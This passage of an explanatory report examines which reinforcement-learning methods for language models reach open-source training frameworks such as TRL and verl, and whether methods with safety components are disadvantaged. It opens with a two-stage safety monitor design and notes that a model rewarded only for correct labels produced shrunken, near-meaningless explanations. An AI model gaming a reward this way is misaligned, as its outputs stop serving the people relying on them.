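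Much of the saving came from checking in two stages. A light first stage, which uses the model's own internal activity, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. If the first stage uses almost no compute and passes on 4% of exchanges, and the second adds 24% to the compute for each of those, the average overhead is about 1%. A company serving millions of users could reasonably hesitate over an extra 24%, but 1% is hardly a reason to do without the protection. However, this design makes the first stage more important, because the stronger classifier checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags.

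## From research paper to framework: which methods become available

If a training framework includes a method, developers can turn it on by changing a setting. To use any other method, they have to write code or switch frameworks. The methods a framework includes could therefore influence how developers train their models, even if they never look at a speed figure.

### Thirty-seven methods out of 1,598

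*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) measured how often new methods reach seven open-source frameworks: verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, AReaL, NVIDIA's NeMo-RL (the successor to NeMo-Aligner), Alibaba's ROLL, and slime. The study began with 6,939 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, published between January 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 1,598 proposed a general method, meaning a new or changed part of the training procedure that is not specific to one task or subject.

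Pan looked for these methods by identifying where each framework offers a choice of algorithm and checking those places at every recorded change to the code. Frameworks often use different names for the same method, so Pan matched each option to a catalogue of 65 methods. Pan also searched the code for citations of the papers and found nine more methods.

By October 2026, 37 of the 1,598 general methods (2.3%) had reached at least one framework, and only seven had reached three or more. The methods that were included were usually added quickly, a median of 30 days after the paper's first version. GSPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates one importance ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token, reached TRL in three days and four other frameworks within a week. Of the 43 other papers that proposed a general method in the same month as GSPO, two reached any of the seven frameworks.

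The number of general methods published per quarter rose from 72 in the first quarter of 2025 to 386 in the first quarter of 2026, but only five to seven from each quarter reached a framework within 180 days, so the share fell from 6.9% to 1.3%. Even so, the number of methods added to frameworks per quarter, regardless of when the methods were published, rose from three in the first quarter of 2025 to ten in the last. If many of the additional papers proposed minor variations on known methods, the falling share could also reflect sensible selection.

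### Large experiments and small changes

Pan then compared 31 included methods from 2025 with a random sample of 150 that no framework had included. Readers coded the papers without knowing which group each paper belonged to.

| Feature of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with at least 30 billion parameters | 41% | 10% |
| Changed a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29% | 9% |
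| Added a training stage, a model or a system component | 26% | 53% |
| Released training code | 44% | 44% |
| Addressed a training failure seen in practice | 84% | 70% |
| Had an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
| Had an author from a company that maintains a framework | 32% | 15% |

Companies favouring their own researchers, which the last row could suggest, can't explain the gaps in model size and small changes to the loss. Only five of the 31 methods reached their own company's framework. Pan also repeated the comparison without papers from companies that maintain frameworks, and both gaps remained, at 32% against 8% for model size and 29% against 10% for small changes to the loss. This check would miss people outside these companies who work closely with a framework's maintainers.

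The gap in small changes is less certain than the gap in model size. Pan chose these two features because they had the largest ratios among those with enough papers. Choosing the largest of several differences makes a chance result more likely to look significant. The gap in model size is large enough that this probably doesn't matter, but the other gap is based on nine included papers.

The percentages can be turned into rough inclusion rates. Frameworks included 31 of the 769 general methods from 2025. If the sample represents the other 738, about 64 of those changed only a coefficient or something similar, and about 390 added a stage, model or component:

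small change to the loss: 9 ÷ (9 + 64) ≈ 12%

added stage, model or component: 8 ÷ (8 + 390) ≈ 2%

Methods that make a small change to the loss were therefore about six times as likely to be available in a framework. Safe RLHF, which adds a cost model, is the type of method that frameworks rarely include. Developers might simply find small changes more useful, but the difference could put methods with extra safety components at a disadvantage regardless of their effect on speed.

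### Few refusals and many unanswered proposals

Maintainers publicly refused or redirected only 12 of the 1,561 general methods that no framework included. Pan searched all 26,960 issues, discussions and pull requests (proposed changes to the code) in the seven projects. For 1,500 of the methods, Pan found no mention of the paper by link, identifier or full title. Another 21 were mentioned only in passing, and people had proposed or requested the remaining 40. Searching by method name turned up slightly more proposals, but about 95% of the methods still had no public record.

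Proposals went unanswered more often than they were refused. Of the 28 pull requests for methods that were never added, 17 were still open after a median of 196 days, and 13 of those had no reply from anyone who had previously merged code into the framework.

TRL's maintainers made ten of the 12 refusals and slime's made the other two. They mentioned the burden of maintaining the code in ten cases and a lack of demand in eight. None of the reasons in Pan's list concerns training speed. The public record therefore better supports the idea that complicated methods stay out because they make work for maintainers than the idea that they train too slowly. However, the record doesn't include private chats or companies' internal code, where a team could have tried a method and abandoned it because it was slow.

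### Methods that save compute and methods that aim at safety

Pan did not record whether a paper claimed to speed up training, so the study can't show whether speed caused inclusion. But Pan did count the problems that papers claimed to address, including the computing resources the critic needs. The table gives the inclusion rates for some of these problems.

| Problem named in the abstract | General methods | Reached a framework | Share |
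|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme importance ratios | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| Cost of the critic | 31 | 6 | 19% |
| Mismatch between generation and training engines | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Noisy updates | 115 | 8 | 7% |
| Rewards that are too rare | 218 | 4 | 2% |
| Answers that become too similar | 156 | 2 | 1% |
| All general methods | 1,598 | 37 | 2% |

Methods meant to avoid the extra compute a critic needs were included in a framework about eight times as often as general methods overall. This gives some support to the premise that selection favours methods that need less compute. However, the comparison is based on only six papers, and methods without a critic are also easier to maintain and tune, which could also explain the difference. The evidence also does not show that removing the critic makes a model less safe.

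Using faster software for generation contributes to the mismatch between engines, so framework builders have added corrections to protect training quality. Three of the 13 recent methods that Pan found in at least three frameworks correct for the mismatch. One of them is truncated importance sampling, which TRL turns on by default when a developer uses vLLM.

The study's published tables do not show what happened to methods aimed at safety. Pan had no label for them, and the rules for counting a method as general would have excluded many of them. New versions of DPO went into a separate category, and a method that works only with a reward for one subject counted as an application. A new procedure for training models to refuse dangerous requests could easily fall outside the 1,598, so its chance of inclusion could be higher or lower than 2.3%.

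Some individual cases are relevant, but they are too few to show a pattern. Neither the catalogue nor the list of proposals has an entry for Safe RLHF, even though verl's developers had timed it in 2024 and needed little extra code to implement it. TRL's maintainers declined RLCR, which rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately, because of low demand, the maintenance burden and overlap with existing features. However, verl includes FAPO, which penalises correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. Three frameworks include GDPO, which normalises several rewards separately before combining them and could help a developer train for both helpfulness and safety.

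Developers can sometimes use a safety reward even when a framework has no built-in option for it. TRL's GRPO trainer accepts a list of reward functions, so a developer can add a safety classifier to the list. This gives a fixed weighting of safety against usefulness, while Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier would need more programming.

### Stable, experimental and removed trainers in TRL

TRL's maintainers publish their reasons for supporting some methods more than others. They divide their trainers into stable ones, which keep working across minor releases, and experimental ones. According to Hugging Face's *Experimental* page, the company may change or remove an experimental trainer in any release without warning, and developers shouldn't rely on one in production. The next table combines the lists in Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation from early in version 1 with Pan's record of removals.

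| Status | Trainers |
|---|---|
| Stable | Supervised training, reward models, DPO, GRPO, RLOO |
| Experimental | PPO, Online DPO, Nash-MD, XPO, KTO, ORPO, CPO, BCO, GKD, MiniLLM, process reward models |
| Removed after a trial as experimental | GFPO, DPPO, PAPO |

Like GRPO, RLOO has no critic and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. The only two stable reinforcement learning trainers therefore both lack a critic.

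PPO's position in TRL has weakened over several releases. The release notes *Major and breaking changes* record that the maintainers removed the original PPO trainer and gave its name to a rewritten version. Hugging Face's *Releases* shows that they later moved PPO to the experimental module, along with ORPO, CPO, Online DPO and several others. The documentation for version 1.9 still includes it there. Pan's catalogue from October 2026 lists PPO in the other six frameworks but not in TRL, so the maintainers may have removed it since, or the catalogue may have missed it.

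Speed is not the main factor in deciding which methods a framework supports. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) says that a method's promotion from experimental to stable depends on how much work it takes to maintain compared with how many people use it. It also says that the maintainers keep the code for GRPO and RLOO almost identical in many places, which makes both easier to maintain. Under this rule, a method with unusual components is at a disadvantage even if it trains quickly. The test results on Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page measure quality rather than speed. An AI judge preferred the answers of a small PPO-trained model 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the supervised model it started from.

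A lack of maintainers' time can affect a method that may be better than its stable alternative, as happened with Online DPO. This method generates new answers during training, which Tang and colleagues found generally gives better results than training on a fixed dataset. When the contributor YangKai0616 proposed a change to the trainer, a maintainer replied that the team had little time and that Online DPO "isn't a top priority trainer". Another maintainer still reviewed the change and merged it on 13 November 2025.

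The maintainers can also promote methods to stable status later. They have since done this for a distillation trainer, and KTO, a method that learns from answers labelled good or bad, was among the next candidates.

TRL also leaves out part of at least one popular method, DAPO. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards prompts for which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* marks this step as unsupported in TRL, while the other six frameworks have it. A TRL user who wants DAPO as published has to write that step or switch frameworks, so in this case the framework does limit the developer's methods.

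Defaults may have more influence than missing options, because they affect everyone who doesn't change them. By default, TRL sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model to zero, although that penalty helps preserve any earlier safety training. A developer can restore the penalty by changing one number, but first has to know that it is off.

### How teams choose a framework

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper by researchers at Meta, compares the speed of verl and TRL. On one of Meta's own moderation tasks, verl processed 4,600 tokens per second per GPU and TRL 1,854, making verl 2.5 times as fast. On school maths problems, verl processed 1,500 and TRL 730, making verl about twice as fast. The paper compares the two only on speed, though it does not say outright that speed decided the researchers' choice.

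The team used GRPO in either case, so this choice of framework did not change the alignment method. They chose GRPO partly because it needs less compute than PPO. When they rewarded only the correct label, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became nearly meaningless. They then added a reward for sound reasoning, scored by a language model or by people. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the F1 score, which combines the share of violations found with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.49 to 0.61. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true gain could be much smaller. The judge model reduced throughput, which the team cared about, and its limited capacity restricted how many answers per prompt they could use.

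Developers of the largest open-weight models seem to choose differently. Pan read the technical reports of 13 such models, each with at least 100 billion parameters. Seven, from five developers, named an in-house system, one named no framework, and one named NeMo-Aligner. The other four named slime, AReaL or NeMo-RL, and in each case the model developer's own company or close partners had built the framework. Published speed figures probably had little influence on these choices, since a company that builds its own framework can measure its speed directly and adapt it to its models.

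For the wider group of developers, Hugging Face compared several frameworks in March 2026:

| | TRL | verl | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads per month | 3.0 million | 101,600 | 3,600 |
| Stars on GitHub | 17,800 | 20,200 | 9,200 |
| Supporting software | Standard, on a single GPU | Ray and a separate generation engine | Ray |
| Preference training | DPO, KTO, ORPO and others | None | DPO |
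| Training at scale | Several machines, no built-in tensor parallelism | Tested with 671 billion parameters | Several machines |

TRL was slower than verl in Meta's test and slower than OpenRLHF in the test by OpenRLHF's developers, yet it had about 30 times as many downloads as verl and over 800 times as many as OpenRLHF. This would be surprising if throughput were most developers' main concern. A likely explanation is that TRL is easier to use, because it runs on one GPU and works closely with Hugging Face's library of models and datasets.

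But download counts are a poor measure of training runs. Automated systems may download a package repeatedly, and teams that install a framework from its source code aren't counted. Other popular tools, such as Unsloth and Axolotl, install TRL as a component, which adds to its download count. Many people also use TRL for supervised training or DPO, where verl's generation speed doesn't matter. TRL has fewer GitHub stars than verl, but a star takes one click and doesn't show that anyone used the software. LLaMA-Factory, another training tool, had 69,000 stars but only 25,600 downloads a month.

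The figures also don't separate the effect of speed from that of hardware support. A team training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters may choose verl because TRL can't easily divide the model among enough GPUs. A student with one GPU may choose TRL because setting up verl would take too long. Both would have made the same choice if the published speedup had been 1.2 times instead of 2.5 times.

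### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had developed the main ideas by the end of the 1980s, but lacked hardware that could train large networks quickly. Graphics processors (GPUs), built for video games, later proved good at the necessary matrix multiplication. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

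For alignment methods, the argument is that existing tools favour some methods and that the losing methods were at least as good. The first claim has reasonable support, because methods that change one coefficient reach frameworks more often than those that add a model, and TRL's maintenance rule favours methods that resemble existing ones. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the related argument that whole types of model, such as deep learning, guide what researchers work on once they become established.

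The second part has much less support. Pan did not test whether the excluded methods work. Included papers more often had experiments with large models, so maintainers may have chosen the methods with better evidence. A team without the GPUs for such experiments could still have had a better idea, and excluding it would be another kind of hardware lottery. Only a test of the excluded methods could show whether this happened.

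The history of DPO and GRPO also counts against a strong version of the argument. Tools influenced which methods were convenient, but a method with a clear advantage could also change the tools. Although DPO suited the existing tools better, developers of reasoning models adopted GRPO to let the model being trained try new solutions, and framework builders then worked on generating answers faster. Hugging Face says that reward models were essential for PPO, became optional with DPO, and then returned as automatic checks, and that its software had to adapt each time.

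### The values that researchers state

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and noted which qualities the authors presented as good. In an early version of the study, performance was among the values in 87% of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). Efficiency and novelty were also among the most common values. Only 15% of the papers connected their work to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm.

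*Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a thesis that includes the study, argues that even technical values such as accuracy and efficiency are not politically neutral. This description fits framework papers fairly well. Framework developers compete on throughput, and none of the six later papers that timed their systems against others measured harmful responses.

But you would expect a paper about faster software to discuss speed, just as you would expect a paper about a safety method to discuss harm. Researchers may also care about things they don't mention in a paper. Birhane and colleagues studied highly cited papers, which may differ from the rest, and chose them from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, before RLHF became common for language models. The Meta researchers wanted high throughput for a system meant to detect harmful content, so one project can value both efficiency and safety.

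The study also can't show that stated values affect which methods other people adopt. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the approach to more areas of computer science, but leaves the question of whether the values are related to citations and funding to future work. Applying the same approach to Pan's 1,598 papers could show whether frameworks more often include methods whose authors emphasise efficiency than those whose authors emphasise safety.
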